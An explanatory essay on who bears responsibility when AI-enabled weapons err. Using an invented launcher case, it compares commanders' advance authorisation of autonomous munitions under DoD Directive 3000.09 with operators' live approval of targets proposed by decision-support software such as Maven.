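# Who answers for an AI system's action: advance authorisation by command and live approval by an operator

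## Two ways to put human authority behind a machine's action

For more than forty years, armed forces have used weapons that find and attack targets by themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980, detects incoming missiles and shoots them down without waiting for its crew. These weapons have mostly been used against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) expects artificial intelligence (AI) to change that, because machine learning lets a computer recognise more kinds of target in busier surroundings. Military headquarters now use AI too, to sift drone footage and other intelligence and suggest what to strike.

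Humans can authorise these machines' actions in two ways. Under advance authorisation, before anyone has detected a particular target, command permits a system to act by itself within stated limits. Under live approval, the system proposes a particular target, and the proposal has no effect unless a human approves it. The difference matters most when someone has to answer for a mistake, because commanders and operators will have made quite different decisions.

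### The launcher case

In an invented example, a brigade is losing soldiers to mobile rocket launchers, lorries that fire from a rack of tubes on the back, then drive off and hide within minutes.

In version A, the brigade commander approves the use of a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until its sensors find something to attack and then dives into it. The approval's operating limits are one valley, two hours, launchers only, and a single attack. The munition compares what its sensors detect with a target profile, which here describes the shape and heat of a heavy vehicle with raised tubes. An operator activates the munition by switching on its search function, and nobody has to approve anything after that. Forty minutes later, the munition finds and destroys a vehicle that fits the profile but is a civilian lorry carrying drainage pipes.

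In version B, the brigade flies a surveillance drone over the same valley. Software at headquarters compares the pictures with the same profile, marks the same lorry as a probable launcher and shows it on an officer's screen. The officer approves the strike and a crew fires a guided missile. If the officer had refused, the lorry would have driven on.

The machine makes the same error in both versions, but the last human judgement before the explosion is different. In version A it is about launchers in general and a valley, while in version B it is about this particular lorry, or at least a picture of it.

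### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

Much of the debate borrows its definitions from the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current version of a policy that dates from 2012. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House ordered an update to the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026. The department does not appear to have published a new text since, so this section uses the 2023 wording.

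An autonomous weapon system, in that wording, is one that after activation "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The category includes operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which don't need an operator's consent to engage but let the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may still track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer to impact by itself.

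Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous then depends almost entirely on what counts as a specific group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft and a particular formation of tanks; a general class, or a particular model of tank, does not qualify. Version A is therefore autonomous, since "launchers in this valley" is a class. If a scout had seen four launchers on a road and the operator had sent the munition after those four, the weapon would have been semi-autonomous, even with no radio link after launch.

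The distinction quickly becomes unclear in practice. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 Just Security article, describes a hard case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. The directive leaves open whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. The same question would arise for the four launchers on the road as soon as they split up.

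One also cannot tell a weapon's category from its hardware. The US company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets by themselves, as supervised by an operator. But its chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security notes that users therefore operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The Turkish Kargu-2 may be the opposite case. Its manufacturer says a human operator conducts its strikes, but some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report on Libya that it had attacked convoys and retreating fighters there without any data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this.

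The software in version B is a decision-support system, which produces assessments or recommendations for a human and applies no force itself. No authoritative definition exists, according to Sari, but lawyers and policy bodies have converged on this one. It implies that at least one human decision comes between the system's output and any use of force. Project Maven, the US programme that detects and classifies objects in video and satellite imagery, is a decision-support system. So is Habsora, which the Israeli military reportedly uses to cross-check phone, image and location data and generate possible targets.

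The distinction matters legally because the law on weapons applies to autonomous weapons. The directive covers only weapon systems, so separate headquarters software like that in version B is exempt from it and from the senior review that many autonomous weapons must pass. Even when an operator is involved, Sari observes that automated processes sometimes reduce the operator's decision to confirmation.

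### In, on and out of the loop

Officials and journalists more often speak of a loop. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, a human on the loop watches and can stop one, and a human out of the loop does neither. The first two terms correspond roughly to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories, and the third covers autonomous weapons without a supervisor. The officer in version B is in the loop, while everyone in version A is out of it. Giving the operator in version A a video feed and a few seconds to abort would put the operator on the loop, which is one of several arrangements that mix the two kinds of authority.

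Brennan Deveraux (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a monograph for the US Army War College, objects to the whole vocabulary. He cites Joseph Chapa, former chief responsible AI ethics officer of the US Department of the Air Force, who says that whether a human is in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop". Version A has nobody in the loop if the loop starts at activation, but it has the commander in it if the loop starts at planning, when the commander chooses the valley, the two hours and the kind of target. Deveraux concludes that humans always control autonomous weapons, because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them.

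He is right that version A is full of human judgement and that talk of loops hides it. But if the loop includes the planning staff, every weapon has a human in the loop, even a landmine, because someone chose where to lay it. We can then no longer tell from the phrase whether a person looked at the lorry. Official statements already have this problem. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report of June 2026, quotes a Defense Department official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase appears in neither the policy section nor the glossary of the directive, which expressly provides for weapons that need no operator after activation. The official's claim is therefore true only if the loop includes the people who planned the weapon's use.

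People can also draw the boundary of a "system" in different places. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that people look for autonomy in the drone itself when it increasingly sits in the software that assigns targets to drones and commands them. The paper would count such software as an autonomous weapon in its own right once it can select and engage targets without an operator. If the brigade in version B removed the officer's approval and let the software pass targets straight to the missile battery, version B would become very like version A, but someone who examined only the missile would see no difference.

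Sari proposes to put less weight on labels and more on how the operator and the system divide the work, which requires knowing what tasks the work involves.

### From a category of targets to one lorry

In military usage, targeting means selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to each. Sari traces the process through NATO doctrine, where it resembles a series of filters. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, decides which sets of targets planners may consider. The commander issues guidance, and analysts then find candidates, locate and describe them, and assess their significance. Reviewers check the intelligence, whether each candidate is a lawful military objective, and whether the rules of engagement (the force's orders on when it may fire) permit an attack. Staff weigh the expected civilian harm and rank the remaining candidates by priority.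 Before firing, the crew must still make a positive identification, confirming that the object they are about to attack is the one on the list.

That full process is called deliberate targeting, and it suits targets that planners already know about, such as a bridge or a depot. Dynamic targeting is for targets that nobody found or chose in time for the plan and that need an immediate response. The crew or staff apply the same criteria in a shorter, less formal sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. US joint doctrine allows for the possibility that they will know less about such a target when they strike it. A typical example is a mobile launcher, which is in the open for only minutes.

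AI tools now assist at every stage, but according to Sari no existing system automates the whole process. An autonomous weapon takes over tasks near the end, chiefly matching an object to a profile, and relies on choices people made earlier. So "the machine selected the target" is only half true of version A, because the commander chose launchers as the type of target and the munition picked out the particular lorry. The judgements in the launcher case are as follows.

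| Judgement | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers are lawful targets and worth attacking | Command, in advance | Command, in advance |
| Where and for how long to search | Commander, as operating limits | Commander, as the drone's task |
| What a launcher looks like to a sensor | Whoever wrote and approved the profile | Whoever wrote and approved the profile |
| This vehicle is a launcher | No human; the munition matches it to the profile | The officer, after the software has matched it |
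| The risk to civilians is acceptable | Commander, from what is known of the valley | The officer, from what the picture and reports show |
| Strike now | No human; the munition attacks within its limits | The officer |

A profile too loose to distinguish rocket tubes from drainage pipes would have caused an error in both versions, and the fault would lie with people who never saw the valley. The officer in version B had a chance to catch the error, but whether it was a real chance depends on how much time and training the officer had and how good the picture was.

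### Kinds of responsibility

Military policies require human responsibility without specifying which kind. A writer for The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, quotes NATO's principles for AI, under which "clear human responsibility shall apply". A person or body is responsible for an outcome if others can rightly attribute it to them, which could mean several things in the case of the dead driver.

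Criminal responsibility falls on individuals, and a court may convict someone only if both their conduct and their state of mind fit the offence. An officer who honestly mistook pipes for rocket tubes is not a war criminal for that reason alone. Superiors also face command responsibility, which in criminal law is liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Soldiers use the phrase in a much wider sense, for a commander's duty to answer for whatever the unit does. Confusing the two senses makes commanders look easier to prosecute than they are.

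Disciplinary responsibility is owed to the armed forces. A commander who skipped a required check, or an officer who approved the strike without looking, may lose a post or receive a reprimand even if nobody committed a crime. State responsibility falls on the country, because international law treats the acts of its armed forces as its own. If an act breaches an obligation, the state owes reparation, even if no soldier is guilty of anything. The driver's family might separately sue the government or the munition's manufacturer for compensation in a national court. The rules on this civil liability, including the immunities that often defeat such claims, differ from country to country.

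Moral responsibility is a matter of whom it is fair to blame, and no court settles it. The officer may deserve some blame for a hurried glance that broke no rule. Some philosophers argue that in version A there may be no one it is fair to blame, an alleged problem known as the responsibility gap.

Accountability, unlike responsibility, means having to explain the outcome to someone who can impose consequences. A person can have either without the other. The careless officer is responsible but will probably never have to account for the outcome if no record survives of what was on the screen. A commander who took every proper precaution may face months of questions from an inquiry and turn out to bear no blame. Official texts tend not to distinguish the two terms, as when the White House requires commanders to remain "responsible and accountable" for protecting civil liberties. Deveraux treats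 accountability more practically, calling for fixed procedures for reporting and investigating unintended engagements and suggesting a database of mishaps like the one the US military keeps for aviation.

Even that proposal needs care in defining "unintended engagement". The Department of Defense directive defines it as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. Version A easily fits this definition. In version B, the officer meant to hit that vehicle but was wrong about what it was. A sensible reading covers both versions, since nobody meant to target a civilian, but a unit reluctant to report itself could argue that version B doesn't count.

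A commander who orders a crime and the soldier who knowingly carries it out can each be fully guilty of it. Courts sometimes divide damages between parties, but blaming one person need not reduce the blame on another. Under the directive, those who authorise the use of a weapon, those who direct it and those who operate it all have the same duty of care, and nothing in it implies that one person's care excuses another's neglect. Similarly, the rules on individual guilt in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, do not affect the responsibility of states.

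One person's actions can still affect how much blame another deserves. If the developers had falsely assured the officer that the software never confused launchers with civilian lorries, the officer would have had better reason to trust it and might deserve less blame. This would be because of what the officer could reasonably believe, not because the developers had used up part of a fixed supply of blame. The officer's excuse would not reduce the blame of a commander who knew the assurance was false and put the software into service anyway.

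## How commanders authorise an autonomous function in advance

In version A of the launcher case, the brigade commander approved a loitering munition for one valley and two hours. The commander was among the last people to make a decision about it. Lawyers had already reviewed the munition as a weapon, senior officials had approved its development and its issue to units, and a higher headquarters had written the rules under which a brigade could use it. Most of these people knew more about the munition than the commander did, but none of them knew where it would fly or who would be underneath. Their approvals therefore allow an army to have the weapon, but only the commander authorises a particular use of it.

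In *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense published an unusually detailed procedure for the early steps. The directive is also the usual source for definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

### Legal review of the weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty, but Pentagon rules require a similar review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Lawyers check the weapon against domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. They must complete a preliminary review before formal development begins and a full review before units receive the weapon.

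The lawyers work from the design, the test results and the intended use. For the munition, they would mainly check whether its sensors and target profile can tell launchers from other vehicles well enough for anyone to aim it at a military objective. They might find it lawful for open country and warn against using it in towns. They answer for the quality of that advice, so a lawyer who ignored a test in which the profile matched a load of pipes has failed at the job. Lawyers who cleared the munition for remote valleys are not to blame if a commander later sends it over a market.

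### Senior review before development and before fielding

Many autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews at the top of the Pentagon. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use), it must pass a second review, in which the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael Horowitz, then the official in charge of the policy, told Breaking Defense that the first review comes when a programme leaves the science and technology stage. Engineers can therefore build and test a prototype before any senior reviewer has seen it.

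At the first review, the three officials mostly judge plans. They must verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, and that someone has planned realistic tests. The weapon must also be able to finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further input. By the second review, the officials need results from tests under realistic conditions, including the enemy's likely countermeasures. They must also verify that training is adequate, that an operator can understand the controls, and that engineers can quickly reprogram the system if it behaves in unintended ways.

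The brigade commander can order a search of one valley for two hours only if somebody has built a clock and a map boundary into the munition and tested that both work. The commander chooses the valley and the duration, while the reviewers answer for the judgement that the munition is reliable enough to give to commanders at all. That judgement involves accepting some errors. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, but it gives no figure for those levels.

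A new version of an approved weapon needs a fresh review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially. Retraining the munition to find fuel tankers might require one, and so might moving it from empty valleys to a port. The directive has no test for "substantially", so somebody in the programme has to judge for each update whether the old approval still covers the weapon.

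Four kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, though not from legal review or testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

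The last three may engage only materiel (equipment, not people). The munition in version A is not exempt, because nobody supervises it and it searches for targets rather than defending.

The first exemption is less secure than it looks because it depends on intention. A drone whose software could attack by itself escapes senior review if the Department of Defense intends to use it only with an operator's consent, as Anduril's chief executive described for the Altius. Two other provisions partly reduce this weakness. The department's acquisition chief must ensure that programmes document each decision to treat a weapon as exempt, before development and again before fielding. The combatant commanders, who run US operations in each region of the world, must ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions without approval. A brigade commander who ran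 short of operators and let such drones attack unsupervised would have to answer for using a capability that no reviewer had approved, even if every drone hit a real launcher.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's senior review requirement in cases of urgent military need. The waiver covers only that requirement, so the separate duties to carry out a legal review and to use the weapon with appropriate care remain.

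Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a reporter describes asking the Pentagon again whether it had assessed any autonomous weapons. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still calls the department largely unforthcoming about specific weapons. Just Security infers from the directive that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but notes that the department has never directly said so. That inference seems too strong, because the directive requires a review of such weapons rather than banning them, and the results of these reviews are mostly secret.

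### Rules of engagement and release authority

Units that have the munition still need permission to use it. Political leaders and senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which set the kinds of target a force may attack and in what circumstances. They know the campaign's aims, the law and allies' concerns, but seldom know about any particular target. They also often require a certain level of command to approve the use of certain weapons. Soldiers call the power to give this approval release authority. In version A, the brigade commander has release authority for the munition.

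Air defence units use three statuses to set when crews may fire. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free" at anything they have not identified as friendly. A general who changes the status from tight to free allows crews to fire at any unidentified aircraft in the area, though the general has seen none of them.

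The people who write the rules answer for what the rules allow. If they had permitted attacks on any heavy vehicle in the valley, the fault for the lorry driver's death would begin with them.

Commanders deciding where to put release authority have to weigh speed against knowledge. Deveraux warns against keeping it at unnecessarily high levels, which is a reasonable worry when a target will drive off within minutes. But a headquarters two levels above a brigade may know things the brigade doesn't, such as that an aid convoy will use the valley road that afternoon. If the brigade holds the authority, someone has to pass that information down.

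### Planning the mission

The brigade's staff are the first people in the chain who know about the valley. The commander uses their reports, maps, weather data and recent drone footage to set the operating limits, and answers for whether those limits were reasonable given the information the staff had or could have obtained.

An invented example shows why nobody could have done this earlier. Suppose tests have shown that the munition matches 90 per cent of the launchers it sees to its profile, and wrongly matches 1 per cent of lorries. If four launchers and 20 lorries pass beneath it in two hours, it would match an average of 3.6 launchers and 0.2 lorries, so about 5 per cent of its matches would be lorries. If 200 lorries pass instead, it would match an average of 2 lorries, and about 36 per cent of its matches would be lorries. The munition attacks the first thing it matches, so these percentages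 are roughly the chances that it kills a lorry driver. Because the risk depends on the traffic, the reviewers in Washington could have known both error rates precisely and still not have known whether it was one in twenty or more than one in three.

The commander's order for version A might read as follows.

> 1. **Task:** Second Battery may launch one loitering munition to find and destroy mobile rocket launchers.
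> 2. **Area:** The valley floor between the bridge and the quarry, except within 500 metres of the village.
> 3. **Time:** Activate between 1400 and 1410. The search ends by 1600.
> 4. **Target:** Use only launcher profile version 3.
> 5. **Number:** One attack.
> 6. **Basis:** Our drone watched the valley road from 1200 to 1330 and saw two launchers and no civilian traffic.
> 7. **Conditions:** Do not activate if you learn of civilian traffic on the road or friendly troops in the area. Report back instead.
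> 8. **If the munition finds no target:** It flies to the marsh north of the quarry, disarms and lands.
> 9. **Authority:** Brigade commander, 1345. This order covers no later mission.

The munition can apply the limits in paragraphs 2 to 5 itself if its designers built them in. It cannot use paragraphs 6 and 7, because it cannot determine why the commander thought the valley was empty or whether that is still true. Those paragraphs are for the operator and anyone who later examines the decision. If the lorry arrived at 1440, an inquiry could use paragraph 6, rather than rely on memory, to judge whether ninety minutes of watching at midday justified assuming the road would be empty in the afternoon.

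### Activation, supervision and termination

The operator who activates the munition usually has the most recent information, chooses when to activate it and can decline to do so. An operator who has just heard that lorries are using the road and activates the munition anyway cannot use the commander's order as a defence, because the order forbade activation in that case. If the operator checked and found no lorries, the operator did the job properly, and whatever went wrong was due to the commander's mistaken assumptions or a change in circumstances.

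Some weapons keep a data link that lets a supervisor stop an attack. The supervisor then also has a duty to use the link when something is visibly going wrong. The directive requires an interface that gives clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

Version A has no supervisor, so the planners must also decide how the mission ends and write those limits into the order. An armed aircraft that has found nothing after two hours still has to come down somewhere, and if paragraph 8 had named a field where people were harvesting, the planners would be responsible for that choice as well.

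### Automatic modes in ship and air defence

Navies and air defence units have authorised machines in advance for decades because an attack can leave too little time for live approval. A missile flying at 680 metres per second, about twice the speed of sound, covers 20 kilometres in about 29 seconds. A ship may get no more warning than that, because the curve of the Earth hides a missile skimming the waves until it is roughly 20 kilometres away.

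The crew cannot spend all 29 seconds deciding, either. Suppose they want to destroy the missile 5 kilometres out, with an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The interceptor needs 5 seconds to get there, and the missile travels another 3.4 kilometres in that time, so the crew must fire when the missile is 8.4 kilometres away. That leaves about 17 seconds to detect it, identify it, decide and fire. If four missiles arrive together and one officer has to approve each shot in turn, the officer has about four seconds for each.

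The crew decide beforehand which mode the system should be in. In manual mode, the Phalanx gun, the ship's last defence, tracks a target and recommends firing, and a sailor presses the button. In automatic mode, it fires by itself at objects based on whether they are approaching, how fast, and whether they could still turn and hit the ship. It doesn't check for the identification signals that friendly aircraft transmit, so the crew must know when a friendly helicopter is there and hold the gun's fire.

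Aegis, the combat system on US destroyers, connects powerful radars to longer-range missiles and offers finer settings. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the 2012 directive, describes these settings in *Army of None* (2018). Crews write rules, called doctrine statements, for how the system should treat objects with particular characteristics. In most modes, a person must still act before a missile launches. In Auto-Special, the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets the rules unless someone stops it. A separate key-operated switch prevents any launch until an officer turns it.

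The US Army's Patriot, which defends ground forces and cities against aircraft and missiles, has a similar pair of settings. In semi-automatic mode an operator must order each engagement, while in automatic mode the system launches at anything it classifies as a threat unless the crew intervene. These classifications can be wrong, as they were when Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in 2003.

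Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, cited Aegis and Phalanx in 2023 as evidence that the department had worked with autonomous weapons "for decades". That record supports advance authorisation for missile defence, but much less of it carries over to version A. Very few civilian objects fly at a ship at twice the speed of sound, so a missile can be identified mostly by its speed and direction. A launcher on the move is harder to identify because it moves and looks much like a lorry. The brigade also has minutes rather than seconds, which may be enough for an officer to look at a picture, as in version B. A stronger argument for letting the munition act alone is that the enemy may jam its radio link and prevent the picture from arriving.

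### Deveraux's four pillars

The directive explains in detail how officials should approve a weapon but gives much less detail on how a commander should decide to use one. In his monograph, Deveraux tries to fill that gap with a framework of four "pillars".

*Certification* concerns the people who plan and carry out missions with autonomous weapons. Deveraux wants one organisation to take charge of their training and suggests the Army's artillery or aviation school. Soldiers who complete it would get a formal skill code in their personnel records. *Authority* covers what a commander must do before using the weapon, which Deveraux compares to other destructive munitions. If a trained and certified staff has planned a lawful engagement, he argues, the commander has exercised the judgement that policy requires and may release the weapon. *Restrictions* include some general limits on targets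 and situations, but Deveraux wants most to come from an employment checklist that requires each unit to work out limits for its own mission. He is wary of sweeping bans because they would leave commanders with a weapon they could hardly use. *Accountability* covers the reporting and investigation procedures already described and a way to pass the lessons to developers and trainers.

He then applies the framework to hunting critical targets, stopping incoming missiles and denying ground to an enemy. For each, he describes past practice and an imagined future mission. He prefers to describe missile defence as human-machine teaming rather than as the use of autonomous weapons. But in Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires without anyone approving the particular shot, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive.

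The framework is useful because it makes specific people responsible for specific preparations. If the operator in version A had no certificate, or the staff left the checklist blank, an investigator would know whose work to examine first. The framework's weak point is its claim about authority, that planning can supply all the human judgement an engagement needs.

### Whether planning supplies the judgement

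Artillery is a good precedent for Deveraux's argument. Gun crews routinely fire at places they can't see, relying on other people's planning, and their guns aren't considered autonomous. The US policy phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is also compatible with his view, because it doesn't require the judgement to come after activation. As Just Security notes, the phrase has no agreed definition, and in 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said that it was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances.

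But artillery differs in the most important respect, because a gun crew's planners choose a particular place where they believe there is a target, and the shell lands at or near that place. The planners in version A chose a valley and a description, and left the munition to find something that matched. They could judge whether launchers were worth attacking and whether the valley was likely to be empty, but not whether the vehicle that came round the bend at 1440 was a launcher, since no such vehicle was in view at 1345.

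How much this matters depends on the target. The Israeli Harpy, a munition that dates from the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions and dives into their source. Few civilian objects emit signals like those of an air defence radar, so a planner who chooses that signal has largely identified the target in advance. Choosing "a heavy vehicle with raised tubes" leaves much more uncertainty about what the weapon will hit, and the calculation about traffic shows how quickly that uncertainty can become a serious risk.

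Deveraux's claim therefore holds for some missions but not as a general rule. Planning can supply enough judgement where the profile fits hardly anything civilian, or where the staff have good reason to expect nothing civilian in the area while the weapon is active. Certification helps only indirectly, by making a staff more likely to notice that a profile is too loose for a busy road. A certified staff that uses such a profile there anyway has exercised no better judgement than an uncertified one. Even a sound plan can go out of date before the weapon strikes, which raises the legal question of how long a commander's assessment remains valid.

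### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher Susannah Kate Devitt proposes that commanders draw up an advance control directive before deploying an autonomous system. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept or refuse if they later became unable to speak for themselves. Commanders would deliberate at a human pace and record what the system may do in circumstances they expect. Her argument covers very slow operations as well as very fast ones, since people can't stay alert through weeks of waiting or deliberate in four seconds.

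The comparison is right that someone can make a real decision in advance and be responsible for it. We don't usually say that a patient who refused resuscitation last year had no part in the decision when their heart stops. The sample order for the valley is already close to an advance control directive, and its most useful part in this respect is the paragraph recording what the commander believed.

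The analogy is weaker in two places. First, patients make these choices about their own bodies, and the choices are legitimate in large part because they consent. The lorry driver consented to nothing, so a commander's directive can make the commander responsible without making the risk acceptable to the driver. Second, a doctor who finds that a directive doesn't fit the case, perhaps because a new treatment exists, can ask what the patient would have wanted, whereas the munition has only its profile and its limits. A commander who relies on a directive therefore has to foresee much more than a patient does, or confine the system to situations where little can depart from the plan.

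### The revision of US policy

The White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. Three months after that date, no new text was public. Vincent's (2026) article of 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, covers a memo about a planned headquarters for the military's scattered drone programmes and mentions no new directive. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues, so some of the rules could stay secret even if the directive is published.

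Under the memo, the planned command must begin operating by 1 October 2027 and the armed services must create career fields for robotics, so the command might become the single home for training that Deveraux wants. Its approved mission, though, is to build and sustain uncrewed capabilities quickly and at low cost. The wording Vincent quotes doesn't mention who may authorise their use.

As CSIS notes, the memorandum also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. The memorandum doesn't change a commander's duty to answer for attacks on the wrong target, which comes from the law of war, military law and the existing directive. Its sentence making commanders "responsible and accountable" concerns civil liberties and doesn't mention such attacks. It also praises an unbroken chain of command and requires the new directive to favour AI systems that respect that chain. Its effect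 on accountability is therefore smaller than some accounts suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, for example, describes it as making the military chain of command, rather than external regulators, accountable for the military's use of AI.

Congress may settle questions that the Pentagon leaves open. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system and to intervene or end its operation. It would also require records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. Read literally, the supervision requirement would rule out version A, in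 which nobody can reach the munition after activation. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote that summer, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

All of these schemes assume that somebody competent has tested the weapon. But Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year would have cut the office that oversees operational testing by two-thirds. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, found that the department's chief AI office lacks some of the staff it needs to carry out the guidance on responsible AI, and has not clearly defined roles in the forum where officials are supposed to resolve problems. The reviewers must check AI weapons against that guidance. If their checks become less thorough, commanders will set operating limits knowing less about how often the weapon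 makes mistakes.

### British policy

Britain reaches a similar position with fewer published procedures. The Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be live supervision or control through parameters that people set beforehand. The second is advance authorisation, so British policy doesn't require anyone to approve each individual target. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review the legality of new weapons under treaty as well as departmental policy.

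The main difference is that Britain has not publicly sorted weapons, as the United States has, into those that need senior approval and those that don't. The government has said that it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any, but it has declined to adopt an official definition of them. A House of Lords committee criticised this in its 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, and recommended adopting one. Ministers thought that a definition would do more harm than good while states were still negotiating. Without one, a British commander who received the munition from version A could not tell from the published policy whether it counted as fully autonomous.

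## How an operator approves a recommendation, and how much judgement the approval contains

In version B of the launcher case, the officer who approved the strike saw a picture of the lorry with the word "launcher" beside it. By then, software had picked that picture out of hours of video, attached the label and put the vehicle at the top of a list. How much judgement the approval contained depends on what the officer could still check.

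### From the drone's camera to the strike order

The first program compares parts of each video frame with the launcher profile, scores each part from 0 to 1 and discards any below a threshold that somebody set beforehand. Suppose the lorry scores 0.94. A second program attaches whatever the brigade's databases hold about the lorry's location, such as a report of rocket fire that morning, and a third ranks the lorry against the other proposed targets. The ranking might reflect how valuable each target would be, how soon it could leave and whether a weapon can reach it. A possible launcher can therefore rank above a confirmed ammunition dump because the launcher could leave sooner.

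The officer sees the results on a map. Each item leaves something out, though an officer with a few minutes could often find out what is missing.

| On the screen | What the officer can't see | How the officer could find out |
|---|---|---|
| "Launcher, 0.94" | How often vehicles with that score turn out to be lorries | Ask for test results from similar roads |
| One still picture | The other frames, some of which may show pipes | Replay the video |
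| A second report of a launcher | Whether it comes from the same drone | Ask the intelligence staff for the original source |
| A position on the map | Its age, and who is nearby now | Ask for a live view |
| First place in the queue | What the software discarded or ranked lower | Open the full list |

A score of 0.94 means a 94 per cent chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if somebody has checked that about 94 in 100 vehicles with that score, in similar conditions, were launchers. People easily read it that way without such a check. As with the loitering munition, the share that are launchers depends on how many lorries use the road.

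The second report can also mislead the officer. It is independent evidence if a radar crew traced the morning's rockets to this bend in the road, but if an analyst wrote it after watching the same video, it only repeats the evidence from the video.

Once satisfied, the officer considers who else might be hurt, perhaps consults a legal adviser, and approves. The strike order gives the missile crew coordinates and a description of the target. The crew usually can't see the lorry, so nobody after the officer is in a good position to notice the pipes.

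Staff do far more work on targets they know about well in advance. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, describes a 230-page US manual on how to identify and approve them. An officer with a fleeting target on the screen has to rely on whatever parts of that work someone has already done.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American tool of this kind is the Maven Smart System, supplied by Palantir and named after Project Maven. It combines image recognition with other intelligence and shows the results on a digital map. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every regional command of the US military used it and that the Pentagon was giving it permanent funding. According to *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a paper from the European think tank cep, Maven helps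 operators identify targets and passes the proposed targets up the chain of command for approval.

Maven's main attraction is speed. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to run a targeting cell of twenty people that performed about as well as one with more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to research cited in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven correctly identified a tank only about 60 per cent of the time, and under 30 per cent in snow, compared with 84 per cent for the corps's soldiers. The software has had more than two years of development since, but an approver still needs to know whether anyone has tested it in the current weather conditions.

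The largest known use of Maven came in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, through Maven to help generate and prioritise targets. Just Security cites reports that the military selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed before Maven, and doubts that each received much scrutiny. (One strike in this period hit a school in Minab, though nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error.)

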